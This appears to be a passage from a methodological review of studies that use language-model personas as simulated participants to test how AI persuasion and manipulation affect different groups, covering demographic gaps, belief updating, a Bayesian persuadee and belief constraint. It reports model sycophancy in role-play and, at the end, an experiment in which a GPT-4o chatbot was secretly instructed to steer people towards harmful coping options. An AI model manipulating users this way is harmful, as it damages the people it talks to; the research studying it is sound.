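In a study of reactions to short videos, AI models shrank some gaps between demographic groups and invented others. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies*, Shrestha, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had 673 American adults watch two Instagram videos each and rate them on 17 seven-point scales for how arousing, dramatic and novel they were. The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni the same videos, along with each viewer's demographics and score on a sensation-seeking questionnaire, and asked the models to predict that viewer's ratings.

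Real viewers under 39 and those 39 or over did not differ significantly in their ratings, but in both models the younger simulated viewers gave significantly higher ratings than the older ones. Real women gave higher ratings than real men, and this difference was smaller in both models. A non-significant difference in the human ratings could still be real, so the researchers also compared the human and simulated gaps directly and found that they differed significantly for both age and gender (p < .01).

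A tester who checked only gender would conclude that these models understate differences between groups, and might enlarge all the simulated gaps to compensate. That would make the false age gap even larger.

The study measured reactions to videos, not beliefs or changes in belief. A model that portrays young people as more excitable viewers won't necessarily portray them as easier to persuade.

### How one simulation can look both flat and stereotyped

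Larger comparisons disagree about whether personas more often exaggerate or understate differences between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) finds exaggeration almost everywhere. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles among Americans in the General Social Survey, but 60% to 69% among simulated respondents. For confidence in banks, the figures are about 1.5% and up to 67%. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) finds that personas often gave very similar answers for groups that differ substantially in real life.

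Some of this disagreement probably comes from the measures. Suppose two equally large groups have averages 10 points apart, and answers within each group have a standard deviation of 25 points. Each group's average is 5 points from the overall average, so group membership explains

$$\frac{5^2}{5^2 + 25^2} \approx 4\%$$

of the variation. Now suppose a simulation gets the 10-point gap exactly right, but its answers within each group have a standard deviation of only 5 points. Group membership then explains $25/(25+25) = 50\%$. The simulated people look heavily stereotyped because they are too similar to others in their own group, even though the gap between the groups is correct.

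The gender-role result could arise this way if the simulated variance within groups were about 5% to 7% of the human variance. That is plausible, because some models produce almost no variation among personas with the same labels. Twins with much richer personas also vary too little. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) notes that the twins in the megastudy by Peng and colleagues varied less than people did on 154 of 164 outcomes. For confidence in banks, the simulated variance within groups would have to be below 1% of the human variance, so a real exaggeration of the gap is more likely there.

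One weakness in the evidence for flattening is that *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* selected pairs of groups that differed greatly in the human data, some of them defined by as many as four characteristics. Gaps chosen for being large are partly due to chance, so even a perfect simulation would tend to show smaller ones.

Simulated personas can understate the variation within groups and exaggerate the differences between them at the same time. *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) found that simulated members of a social group were more alike than real members, while the model's stereotypes of different groups were extremely far apart. A tester should therefore report the gap between groups in points and the spread within each group separately, because the percentage of variation explained combines the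 two.

### Personas and people judging false claims

Three studies of misinformation come closer to measuring susceptibility, but only one measures a change of belief. *Persuasion at Play* (Borah, Mihalcea and Pérez-Rosas, 2025) introduces a framework called PANDORA, in which people and personas see a news claim with one argument for it and one against it, then judge whether the claim is true. Control participants judge the claims without the arguments. The demographic groups are women and men, people under 30 and over 60, and rural and urban people.

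Borah and colleagues conclude that their personas closely reflect human demographic patterns. They mainly compare how often each group was correct after reading the arguments. To measure how much the arguments changed each group's scores, we subtracted the published scores without arguments from the scores with them. The table shows the differences in percentage points for people on two sets of claims and for GPT-3.5 personas on one.

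| Group | People, rumours | GPT-3.5 personas, rumours | People, news headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −9 | +37 | −30 |
| Men | −6 | +40 | −12 |
| Over 60 | −3 | +30 | +1 |
| Under 30 | −2 | +41 | −17 |
| Rural | +2 | +41 | −23 |
| Urban | +5 | +44 | −26 |

On the rumours, the simulation got the sign of all three gaps right. Among both people and personas, men did better than women by 3 points, and so did urban participants compared with rural ones. But the arguments made most of the human groups less accurate and all the personas much more accurate. A simulation can apparently reproduce gaps between groups while getting the direction of the average effect wrong.

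The personas' improvement is also hard to interpret. Without arguments, they judged only 22% to 32% of the rumours correctly, when guessing at random would get about half right. The personas also read real Twitter and Reddit replies, while the human participants read arguments written by GPT-3.5.

The human results are too imprecise to confirm the gaps. Borah and colleagues recruited two people per group to read the arguments and two more as controls, so the −9 for women compares two women with two other women. Even if each pair gave 120 independent judgments, a gap in the table would have a standard error of about 9 points. This imprecision is visible in the last column, where the age and rural–urban gaps both change sign on the headlines. Every participant had at least a bachelor's degree, so the study can't test differences by education.

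*BELIEFSIM* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a later framework, adds beliefs to the demographic labels to predict whether a particular person will judge a claim to be true. The task does not involve trying to change the person's belief. The two datasets cover 409 people who each judged the same 100 headlines and 318 people who each judged three rumours.

The researchers gave personas beliefs taken from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes. A persona described as "older" might receive the answer that older Americans most often give about their satisfaction with life or corruption in the media. The models predicted people's judgments less accurately with demographic labels alone than with no persona. Combining the labels with these beliefs raised accuracy from 56.8% to 65.6% on the rumours and from 88.9% to 90.9% on the headlines.

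The reported improvement is probably inflated, since the researchers tried seven kinds of belief and reported the most accurate. The 88.9% without a persona also shows that a good score doesn't require information about the individual. Every "older" persona receives the same typical beliefs, so the method can't identify which older people are unusual. It also simulates one characteristic at a time, so it would have to run Ruth, an older woman, once as "older" and once as "female".

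BELIEFSIM includes a useful check for group differences that appear in a model's answers but not in people's. It takes claims on which two groups of people gave the same mix of answers, then swaps the group label in the prompt, for example from "rural" to "urban". A good simulation should rarely change its answer. Llama and DeepSeek models changed theirs much more often than Mistral, and across models the changes were most frequent for education and living area. The models seem to associate being less educated or rural with differences in belief that the human answers don't support. After further training on survey and misinformation data, the changes almost disappeared. That is the right result for these claims, but a model that always ignored the labels would also pass, so testers should also try claims on which the groups differ.

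Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026), in *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, also measured belief without trying to persuade anyone, as well as willingness to share false claims. They used three surveys, on health (486 Americans), climate change (377 Americans) and the politics of COVID-19 (708 South Koreans). The models, which included GPT-5.1, received each participant's demographics, attitudes and media habits, along with details of the people the participant talked to.

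Choi and colleagues then fitted regressions that predict the answers from the profiles. The profiles explained 4% to 23% of the variation in people's answers and 58% to 87% of the variation in simulated answers. Part of this difference arises because the researchers averaged the outputs of 13 model set-ups before fitting the regressions, which removes random variation, while each real answer came from one person. Belief and sharing were also more strongly correlated in the simulations (0.74 to 0.96) than among people (0.34 to 0.61, depending on the survey).

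Averaging can't easily explain which parts of the profile mattered. When the researchers removed information about personal networks from the regressions, predictions of human answers became substantially worse, but predictions of simulated answers hardly changed. The simulated answers depended too heavily on attitudes and behaviour, such as trust in science, political leaning and social media use. If Ruth's prompt said that all her friends had lost money in investment funds, a simulation like this might barely use that fact and rely on her stated distrust instead.

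### When errors cancel

A housing experiment shows how errors about groups can disappear in an average. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight small open-weight models with 843 Americans. Each person rated their support, from 1 to 4, for building affordable housing two miles from their home and for building it an eighth of a mile away. The difference between the two ratings measures a change in attitude caused by distance rather than by a persuader.

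Support fell by 0.465 points on average when the housing was closer. It fell 0.285 points further among homeowners than among renters, averaged across three political groups. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to this gap, at 0.242 points, and was the only one of the eight models to meet the researchers' criterion for matching it. The table shows the gap within each political group.

| | People | Qwen 2.5 14B | Error |
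|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.194 | 0.181 | −0.013 |
| Republicans | 0.335 | 0.044 | −0.291 |
| Independents | 0.326 | 0.500 | +0.174 |
| Average | 0.285 | 0.242 | −0.043 |

Among Republicans, the model almost erased the difference between how owners and renters react to nearby housing. It exaggerated that difference among Independents, and the two errors largely cancelled out. A planner who used the simulation would conclude that Republican owners and renters react almost identically, but among real people the difference was largest for Republicans.

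The human figures are uncertain too. If the three political groups were measured equally precisely, each human gap would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±0.18. The model's error for Republicans is too large to be due to chance, but its error for Independents might be partly noise. The human gaps may not differ from each other, so the strongest conclusion is that the model created much larger differences between political groups than the human data support.

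Even the match on average depended on the order of the questions. The simulated owner–renter gap was about 0.06 in the half of sessions that asked about the nearer site first and 0.43 in the half that asked about the farther site first, so the average of 0.242 is far from both. Among human participants, the gap differed by only 0.036 between the two orders, which was not significant.

Cai and colleagues also found that simulated answers varied too little, which can make a simulation look stereotyped. They compared answers among people with the same political affiliation and housing situation. In a typical group, Qwen's variance was about a tenth of the human variance. For three other models it was zero, so every simulated Republican renter, for instance, might give the same answer. Newer or larger models may do better, although performance did not improve consistently with size among the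 eight models tested.

### Proposed causes

One explanation is that models learn about groups from text written by people outside those groups. Li and Ji cite a paper on flattened and misportrayed identity groups by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), who are associated with this argument. A model may have been trained on many descriptions of old people but few texts whose writer is identifiably old. When asked to answer as a 71-year-old, it may produce an outsider's idea of one.

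Choi and colleagues provide some indirect support. They examined 42,583 chains of reasoning that models produced while judging claims. Trust in science and political leaning appeared often in them, but personal networks appeared less often. The researchers also searched the open training data of the model OLMo and retrieved 187 passages that link misinformation to characteristics in the profiles. Trust in science, social media use and health literacy appeared frequently in those passages.

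This is consistent with models overusing whatever people write about most. But it is a correlation, and 187 passages are a tiny selection from an enormous body of text. Most of the models Choi and colleagues tested were also trained on different, undisclosed data. A stronger test would be to change how the training text describes a group, retrain the model and see whether the simulated gap changes.

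A second explanation, well supported for individuals, is that demographic labels contain little information. In the video study, Shrestha and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on people's ratings. Adding viewers' profiles to information about the videos increased the share of variation the model explained by only 2.6 percentage points. A language model that gives its best guess for "Republican renter" will give nearly the same answer every time, because nothing in the label would lead it to vary its answer.

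Sparse labels therefore explain why simulated people within a group are too similar. They don't explain why the gap between groups is wrong, because a good guess for each group would still give the correct gap. They also don't fully explain the poor predictions for individuals, because Qwen made little use of the information it had. When Shrestha and colleagues shuffled the profiles among viewers, Qwen's agreement with people fell only from 0.14 to 0.12 (1 is perfect agreement), while Gemini's fell from 0.14 to 0.02.

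A third possible explanation is that models are trained to be agreeable and correct. If every persona recognises a false claim, no group can believe it more than another. This nearly happened in the PANDORA study, where Llama and Qwen personas from every group judged a set of widely circulated false claims correctly at least 96% of the time. The study had no human judgments of the same claims, so we can't tell how large a difference between human groups the personas missed.

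Other evidence counts against this as the main cause. In BELIEFSIM, Borah and colleagues found that the models' knowledge of the facts affected their predictions but was not the main reason for their errors. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), every demographic persona scored higher on conspiracy belief than people did, whereas training towards correct answers should have made the personas score lower. For agreeableness, the most direct test would be to compare the same personas before and after the models are trained to follow instructions, but the video, housing and misinformation studies used models that had already had this training.

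### Scoring a simulated age gap

Human experiments have not yet reliably shown that AI persuasion differs by age or education, so this example is invented. Suppose an AI persuader moves people under 30 by 4 points and people over 70 by 6, the two groups are equally large, and two simulations of the experiment produce different results.

| | Under 30 | Over 70 | Average | Gap | Sign | Ranking | Error in the gap |
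|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 6 | 5 | 2 | | | |
| Simulation F | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | Fails | Fails | 2 points too small |
| Simulation G | 2 | 12 | 7 | 10 | Passes | Passes | 8 points too large |

Simulation F shows no gap between the two groups, so it can't be used to tell which is more susceptible. Simulation G correctly shows which group is more susceptible but exaggerates the gap fivefold. With only two groups, checking the sign of the gap is the same as checking the ranking. Rescaling G to correct its average would still leave a gap of about 7 points.

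G is good enough for deciding which group to recruit more of. F is better for estimating harm, because it is off by 1 point for each group, while G is off by 2 points for young people and 6 for old people. As with measures of change, the tester should choose the criterion before seeing the results.

In the housing experiment, too, the model that best matched the ranking of people's average support did not come closest to the actual levels. Cai and colleagues compared averages across 27 combinations of political affiliation, housing situation and question. Gemma 2's averages had the highest correlation with people's, at 0.80, but a typical error of 0.64 points on the four-point scale. OLMo 2 had a smaller typical error, 0.50 points, although its correlation was about zero.

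Human experiments can detect a simulation that exaggerates group differences much more easily than one that flattens them. If the true age gap is 2 points, the earlier sample-size calculation gives about 1,225 people to show that G's 10-point gap is wrong, but about 19,600 to show that F's gap of zero is wrong. A simulation with no age differences will therefore pass most tests that researchers can afford.

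F is therefore a good baseline. It assumes that the average effect applies to everyone regardless of age, just as the item-mean baseline gives everyone the average answer. A simulation used to estimate how much more susceptible older people are should come closer to the human gap than F does. G doesn't, because its error is 8 points and F's is 2.

Changing "71" to "25" in Ruth's prompt shows how the model uses age, but it creates a 25-year-old widow who has retired from a school. Real people over 70 also differ from people under 30 in health, savings, education and experience with computers, and the gap in susceptibility between the age groups includes the effects of all these differences. To reproduce that gap, the tester should sample complete profiles from each age group and compare the average effect of manipulation in each.

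## Checking the effect of prior conviction

In human experiments, confident people are less likely to switch to an AI advisor's answer. To find out whether a simulated believer is as hard to persuade as a real one, a tester has to check that the simulation starts with a belief the person could actually hold and that it gives up that belief about as easily as the person would. Language models are bad at starting with such a belief unless the tester supplies it, and the same model can keep a belief or drop it easily depending on the prompt.

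### Starting from the right belief

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) tested both parts on the same people. The researchers asked 391 people in the UK for their stances on three topics, showed them Reddit comments, and asked again. Six models then simulated each person's second answer.

When the researchers gave the models each person's real initial stance, five of the six showed no systematic error, although the size of their errors about individuals varied a lot. When the models had to generate the initial stance themselves, all six failed to reproduce people's real stances or the changes that followed. The models generated neutral positions too often and couldn't rank the comments by how convincing people found them.

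The simulated people also changed their stance more often than real people, but by smaller amounts. A simulated panel could therefore lack people whose stance shifts a lot, even if its average shift matched that of real people.

Model-generated starting beliefs are also too similar to each other. On nine questions from the European Social Survey, the most common answer accounted for about 30% of real responses on average, but about 46% of responses from the digital twins that Suchecki and Florès built. Two models could also err in opposite directions when simulating the same people. On whether immigrants make a country a better place to live, Gemini's twins were 0.27 standard deviations more negative than the real respondents, while GPT-5-mini's were 0.73 more positive. A persuader arguing for immigration would therefore face a more sceptical panel than the real one with Gemini's twins, and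 a more sympathetic one with GPT-5-mini's.

These errors make it hard to interpret studies in which the twins generate their own initial opinions. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open-weight models the demographics and personality scores of 341 people. Each twin rated a political statement, saw the same ratings from other participants that its human counterpart had seen, and could then revise its answer. The twins generally changed their answers more than people did, and whether a twin changed its answer was only weakly related to whether its human counterpart did.

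Proma and colleagues also correlated each change in answer with the distance between the first answer and the average of the others' answers. This correlation was higher for 11 of the 12 models than for people, which suggests that the models conform more than people do. But both quantities subtract the first answer, so random noise in that answer creates some correlation even without influence. The twins' first answers also had a correlation of at most 0.31 with the real ones, so many twins were responding to a disagreement that their human counterparts never had.

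The remedy takes little effort, since the tester can ask the real person first and put the answer in the prompt. For an invented persona such as Ruth, the tester can draw the starting belief from a human survey. This sets her position but not how firmly she holds it. For people, those are separate questions, so the prompt should state firmness on a separate line.

### Predicting which reply changed a mind

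The Reddit forum ChangeMyView has a large record of real people who did or didn't give up a stated opinion. Users post a view with their reasons and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster marks that reply with a delta symbol.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used this record to build 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta. Eight models played the poster, read each reply separately, and decided whether it had changed their view.

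The study scores the models with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters most when one answer is much more common than the other. If 95% of replies fail, a model that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time, but its kappa is 0.

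Exactly half the replies in this dataset succeeded, so chance agreement is 50% however often a model answers "yes", and the formula reduces to $\kappa = 2p_o - 1$. The eight models scored between 0.079 (GPT-4o-mini) and 0.178 (GPT-5.5), which means the worst model's answers matched the posters' 54% of the time and the best model's matched 59% of the time.

The models made about the same number of errors, but of very different kinds. The table, calculated from the published error rates, shows how often three of them accepted a reply.

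| Model | Replies that changed the poster's mind | Replies that did not | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% | 0.11 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 75% | 0.09 |

GLM rejected most of the arguments that had persuaded people, while Gemini accepted most of the arguments that had not. With the same posts and replies, a tester would therefore get a panel that was hard to persuade from GLM and one that was easy to persuade from Gemini. Neither panel would be much better than chance at showing which arguments work.

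Random variation in the outputs doesn't explain this, since seven of the eight models gave nearly the same judgments when Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment. The models also agreed with each other more than with people (kappas of 0.19 to 0.55), so a panel of several models would probably keep many of their shared errors.

Some of the disagreement comes from flaws in the human record. A poster may have been persuaded later in the discussion, or may never have read the losing reply. No human readers attempted the same task, so we don't know how close to 1 a good judge could get. The models also had only the text of the post, without any information about the person who wrote it.

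### What made posters and models resist

Chen and colleagues then looked for features of the text that predicted a change of mind. Views stated in rigid terms, with many words such as "certainly" and "nothing", were harder to change in both people and models. Views stated in longer posts were also harder to change, especially in the models. A difference in length that lowered the odds of a change of mind by 5% for people lowered them by 17% for the models.

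The pairs are a poor test of conviction because every post appears equally often with a winning reply and a losing one. People who wrote long, rigid posts therefore changed their minds exactly as often in this dataset as everyone else. This makes the results weak evidence that models reproduce the effect of rigid opinions and exaggerate the effect of elaborate ones.

The small human effects can arise only because the regression also adjusts for features of the replies. For example, if long posts attract long replies, and long replies are more persuasive, then a long post will look harder to overturn than a short post with an equally long reply. The models judged each reply separately, so the post could have a large effect on their answers. The difference between people and models is therefore at least partly due to the sampling.

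The dataset also excludes posters who never gave a delta to a direct reply, and this group probably includes the firmest believers. To measure the effect of conviction, researchers would need to sample posts whether or not anyone changed the poster's mind.

The results for features of the replies don't have this problem. People were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new content, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the post. Replies that relied only on emotion persuaded 42% of posters but only 24% of simulated ones. The human figure comes from about 60 replies, so it could plausibly be from 29% to 54%, but even the bottom of that range is above the models' average. This is worrying for tests of manipulation, because a simulated Ruth might resist an appeal to her dead husband that would move a real widow.

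### Playing the believer or observing one

Chen and colleagues repeated the task with one change to the prompt. The model acted as an outside observer instead of playing the poster, and predicted whether the reply had changed the poster's mind.

All eight models became more resistant when prompted as observers. Gemini had accepted about 80% of all replies when it played the poster, but accepted about 20% as an observer. Its kappa fell slightly, from 0.09 to 0.06, so it went from accepting too many replies to accepting too few. GLM, which was already resistant, gave the same answer under both prompts 90% of the time.

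The researchers suggest that role-play brings out sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whoever is talking to them. In role-play, the argument is addressed to the model, while a model acting as an observer has no speaker to agree with. People tend to show the opposite pattern, since they usually think persuasive messages affect others more than themselves.

An observer prompt could help a tester whose simulated believers give in too easily, and it brought the effects of most text features closer to the human ones. But it lowered acceptance unevenly, by 24 to 26 points for replies that used logical argument and by 14 to 20 points for those that did not. Switching prompts could therefore change which persuader looks most effective, as well as how effective they all look.

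### Belief after every message

Moore and colleagues use PersuasionTrace, a platform where people rate their agreement with a claim after every message from the persuader. These ratings show how a belief changed during a conversation, which a single verdict can't. The largest group to discuss the same claim was 84 Americans, who talked to GPT-5 for four turns about whether social media are making people stupid.

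The researchers sorted these 84 people into two groups by their belief paths. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 44 who barely moved changed by 0.039 on average, and the other 40 changed by 0.437. The second group moved mostly early in the conversation, then partly drifted back. A simulated persuadee whose rating rises by the same amount after every message could match their final ratings but not the path they took.

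People who initially agreed most strongly with the claim were more likely to be in the group that moved far. Each additional standard deviation of initial agreement nearly tripled the odds. This seems to contradict the finding that confident people resist, but it could be a result of how movement was measured. The persuader always argued towards the other side of 50, so people who started at 95 had much more room to move than people who started at 55. Some of the movement among those who strongly agreed could also be regression to the mean. The control group, which discussed unrelated topics, had only nine people, too few to show how far such people drift without persuasion. It may also be easier to argue against the claim than for it.

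Moore and colleagues tried to simulate such people using a language model with a plain prompt. They gave the model the starting rating, and it replied to each message and reported its current belief. To test whether the model responded to the quality of the arguments, they replaced GPT-5 with a "naive" persuader that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false.

These bare assertions moved the model further than GPT-5's arguments did. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, the simulated persuadee started at 3% agreement and stayed there after GPT-5 argued with it. The naive persuader moved it from 3% to 92%. The naive persuader ranked second of six by how far it moved this model, ahead of four frontier models.

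Real people are unlikely to respond like this, although nobody tested the naive persuader on them. Repetition makes statements seem somewhat more truthful to people, so their views might shift slightly. But an 89-point jump can't be a realistic response from a firm opponent.

The simulated believers' resistance also depended on which side they were on. Moore and colleagues gave a second model the same kind of prompt with a list of related beliefs added. Its agreement that felons should regain the right to vote rose from 1% to 93% when GPT-5 argued in favour, but when it started at 99% and GPT-5 argued against, it didn't move. Both starting points are equally extreme, so the number in the prompt can't explain the difference. The model's own leaning on the issue is a likely cause. A tester should therefore try persuasion in both directions on each claim, because a panel that seems to resist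 persuasion may only be resisting conclusions the model already leans against.

### Writing resistance into the persona

Adding a political identity or a personality doesn't reliably make simulated believers harder to persuade. Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues (*Green Bots versus Red Bots*, 2026) compared political personas with human benchmark data and found that the personas captured broad partisan positions but varied too little within each group and reproduced stereotypes. The researchers then ran 1,080 conversations between agents with different personality traits to see which styles of argument persuaded which agents.

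The conversations reproduced the patterns that theories of persuasion predict, but the changes in belief were larger than in human baselines. Agreement with theory is weak evidence that the personas respond as people do, because the models were presumably trained on text about those theories. The human validation covers the personas' political positions and the overall size of the belief changes, but it doesn't show that an agent described as agreeable is persuaded by the same arguments as an agreeable person.

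In *A Thousand Faces*, Zhuang and colleagues instead give each persona reasons to resist. Their 1,000 personas cover 200 topics, with five personas per topic who doubt the same facts for different reasons. Each background describes the experiences that support the persona's view, the sources they trust, the counterarguments they have already heard and what could make them reconsider. The researchers also instruct the model to separate accepting one point from changing its overall position, and not to give a repeated argument extra weight.

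This does make the simulated believers more consistent. One persona, Fiona Blake, has a background in which she once had to distinguish real receipts from estimates in her walking group. When a persuader told her how much the British government had spent on housing asylum seekers, she asked in all three runs whether the total had been reported directly or reconstructed from other figures. Without the background, the model gave three different kinds of reply.

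The benchmark's human validation covers how the personas talk, but not how their beliefs change. Three computer science graduate students rated 400 conversations without knowing which benchmark each came from. On a scale from 1 to 7, they gave these personas 6.73 for how well their reasons fitted their circumstances, compared with 5.73 for personas from an older benchmark. GPT-5.4 also rated how consistently the personas stayed in character. It gave them 8.06 out of 10, almost the same as the 8.02 it gave people in real conversations about charitable donations.

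Readers can tell why Fiona is sceptical, but they can't tell whether a real person with her history would hold out as long. Persuaders' success rates on this benchmark are low partly because of its instructions and its strict definition of success. The rates can show which persuader is better at finding a persona's stated objections, but not what share of real sceptics would give in.

### A persuadee that calculates its beliefs

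The plainly prompted model both wrote the replies and chose the belief ratings. Moore and colleagues' alternative separates these tasks by storing the beliefs in a Bayesian network, a set of statements with probabilities and rules for how they affect each other.

To build the network for a claim, one language model lists four related beliefs. For the claim about social media, one of these is that constant use of algorithmic feeds shortens people's attention spans. A second model estimates how likely a random American adult is to hold each combination of beliefs, and the program uses these estimates to set the strength of the links. After unclear links and beliefs that no longer connect to the claim are removed, the 27 networks contain about 3.5 related beliefs on average.

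Each persuadee then gets a starting belief in the claim and one of three characters, which respond to logic, emotion or authority. When the persuader sends a message, the simulation takes three steps:

1. A language model splits the message into at most five separate arguments. It scores which beliefs each argument concerns, how strongly it supports the persuader's goal, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or authority.
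2. The program updates the probabilities in the network.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new probabilities.

The second step is ordinary arithmetic. For an argument that supports a belief, the program multiplies the odds of that belief by

$$LR = 1 + f \cdot 2(p - 0.5)$$

where $p$ is how strongly the argument supports the persuader's goal, from 0 to 1. The force $f$ is larger if the argument is relevant to the belief and its style suits the persuadee's character.

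Suppose an argument about attention spans has $p = 0.9$ and $f = 0.25$. Then $LR = 1 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 1.2$. If a persuadee was 50% sure that feeds shorten attention spans, the argument raises their odds from 1 to 1.2, which is a probability of 54.5%. If they would accept the main claim with 66% probability when this belief is true and 34% when it is false, their agreement with the main claim rises from 50% to only 51.5%.

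This arithmetic makes extreme beliefs harder to move. The same argument raises a belief of 50% by 4.5 points but a belief of 10% by only 1.8 points. It also prevents a simple assertion from moving a belief from 3% to 92%, since one weak argument changes the odds only slightly.

The resistance of firm believers is an assumption of the model, not something it learned from people. In Moore and colleagues' own human data, the people who agreed most strongly at the start more often made large shifts. The network also stores only the probability, so it can't distinguish someone who answers 90 after years of thought from someone who answers 90 on a whim.

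### How well the calculated beliefs match people

The table compares the Bayesian persuadee with the two prompted models. Apart from the human-likeness score, lower is better.

| Measure | Bayesian network | Plain prompt | Prompt with related beliefs | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness (0 to 100) | 81.3 | 64.7 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
| Gap between arguing for and against | 0.077 | 0.154 | 0.236 | – |
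| Extra movement from bare assertions | −0.069 | +0.076 | +0.098 | – |
| Error in replaying real people | 0.1429 | 0.1454 | 0.1450 | 0.1507 |

The Bayesian persuadee scores much better on the middle two rows. It is less biased towards one side of an issue, and it moves less in response to bare assertions than to GPT-5. The naive persuader fell to last place among the six when the Bayesian persuadee was the target. Avoiding these two obvious faults is a good reason to prefer it to a plain prompt, but doesn't show that its beliefs change like a person's.

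The human-likeness score is less impressive than it looks because the judge was another language model, GPT-5.4. It read the conversation and the belief ratings and estimated how human the persuadee seemed. If language models are wrong about how people change their minds, a model judge may well be wrong in the same way. Moore and colleagues would need human judges, or a direct comparison of belief paths, to rule this out.

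The last row is the only one that compares the simulations with specific people. The 84 participants in the social media group had also rated the related beliefs before and after the conversation. For each person, the researchers ran a simulation three times from matching beliefs and measured how far the results were from what that person reported. For the human column, they compared people with others who had started from similar beliefs.

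The Bayesian persuadee had the smallest error, but the best and worst simulations differed by only 0.0025, or a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale. Moore and colleagues call this a pilot result. Only one of the three parts of the error concerns the final belief in the claim itself, while the other two concern the related beliefs. A more demanding comparison would include two baselines, one predicting that nobody changes their mind and one predicting that everyone with a similar starting belief changes by the average amount. A simulation that can't predict better than these baselines hasn't identified who will resist persuasion.

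The simulation also can't be used to find out who is susceptible to which kind of argument, because its designers assigned those susceptibilities. If a tester finds that the emotional personas are vulnerable to emotional appeals, that result only reflects how the personas were written. The designers have little human evidence for these assignments. Among 32 people, and in an earlier dataset of 750 debates, persuaders who appealed more to their own credibility were somewhat less successful. This correlation across conversations doesn't show how many people respond mainly to authority, or whether such people exist as a type.

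### Beliefs that fit together too well

People's opinions are often inconsistent. Someone may want higher taxes on the rich and stricter limits on immigration, or distrust banks in general but like their local bank. Political scientists use the term *belief constraint* for how well a person's position on one issue predicts their position on others.

Simulated people have too much of it. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 questions about attitudes. One of their measures is the share of all variation that a single underlying dimension, such as left to right, can explain. If every pair of the 52 answers had a correlation of $r$, that share would be

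$$\frac{1 + 51r}{52}$$

It is about 12% with a correlation of 0.1 and about 31% with 0.3, so a modest increase in every correlation makes the whole population look much more one-dimensional. (These correlations are invented.) The second measure is how well the answers as a whole can be predicted from each other.

Constraint was much higher among simulated respondents than real ones. Accounting for the persona's traits reduced it far more in the simulations than in the human data, which fits the evidence that models stereotype demographic groups. The simulations also overemphasised the main dimension and lacked the weaker patterns that cut across it. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends that evaluators treat a structure cleaner than the human one as a failure, even though it can look like quality.

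Barrie and Cerina measured attitudes at one point in time, so we can only infer how this would affect a simulated change of mind. It could cause errors in two opposite directions.

First, a change in one belief could spread too far. Suppose trust in investment funds and trust in financial regulators have a correlation of 0.2 among people and 0.8 among personas, with the same spread of answers. If a persuader raises trust in funds by 10 points and trust in regulators follows in proportion to the correlation, it rises by 2 points in a person and 8 in a persona. The tester would conclude that one sales pitch had changed Ruth's whole outlook on finance. Real beliefs may not follow each other like this, since a correlation between people doesn't show how one person's beliefs change. But a model that has learned which opinions go together may well change them together. Li and Ji's results are consistent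 with this, since the effects of climate messages on belief and action were closely related in one simulation but unrelated among people.

Second, a persona whose beliefs are tightly connected could be too hard to persuade. A persuader who wants to sell the real Ruth a fund might notice that she distrusts salespeople but trusts anyone from her church. If her persona turns "distrusts people who sell investments" into distrust of everyone, the persuader couldn't use that trust. The persona would be most resistant to manipulation that exploits a person's inconsistencies, so a test with such personas would make that kind of manipulation look harmless.

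Which error is larger probably depends on the model and the topic. Pohl and colleagues observed small, frequent shifts, which suggests that simulated believers don't usually resist completely and then change their views all at once.

The Bayesian persuadee might have the same problem, because a language model estimated how its beliefs are connected. An alternative is to estimate those connections from human answers, as *Beyond Demographics* (Chuang, Nirunwiroj and colleagues, 2024) did with a survey covering 64 topics.

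A tester can check for both errors with one experiment. People and personas rate several related beliefs, hear an argument against only one of them, and then rate them all again, while control groups hear an unrelated argument. If, for every 10 points the targeted belief moves, the other beliefs move 2 points among people but 8 among personas, the simulation spreads the change too far. If the targeted belief moves among people but not among personas with the same starting ratings, the simulated believers are too hard to persuade.

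## Checking psychological vulnerability

Researchers can ask people how firmly they believe something, but they have good reasons not to test manipulation on people who are lonely, distressed or prone to delusion. Simulated personas are therefore most useful for studying these vulnerable groups, but testers also have the least human data on them to check the personas against.

### Who the human experiments leave out

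Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether AI could manipulate the emotional and financial decisions of 233 people. In the emotional half, 117 participants considered self-esteem problems, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work. Each problem came with four ways of coping, one constructive and three harmful, such as blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a GPT-4o chatbot for at least ten turns. Some talked to a neutral chatbot and others to one with a hidden instruction to steer them towards a particular harmful option.

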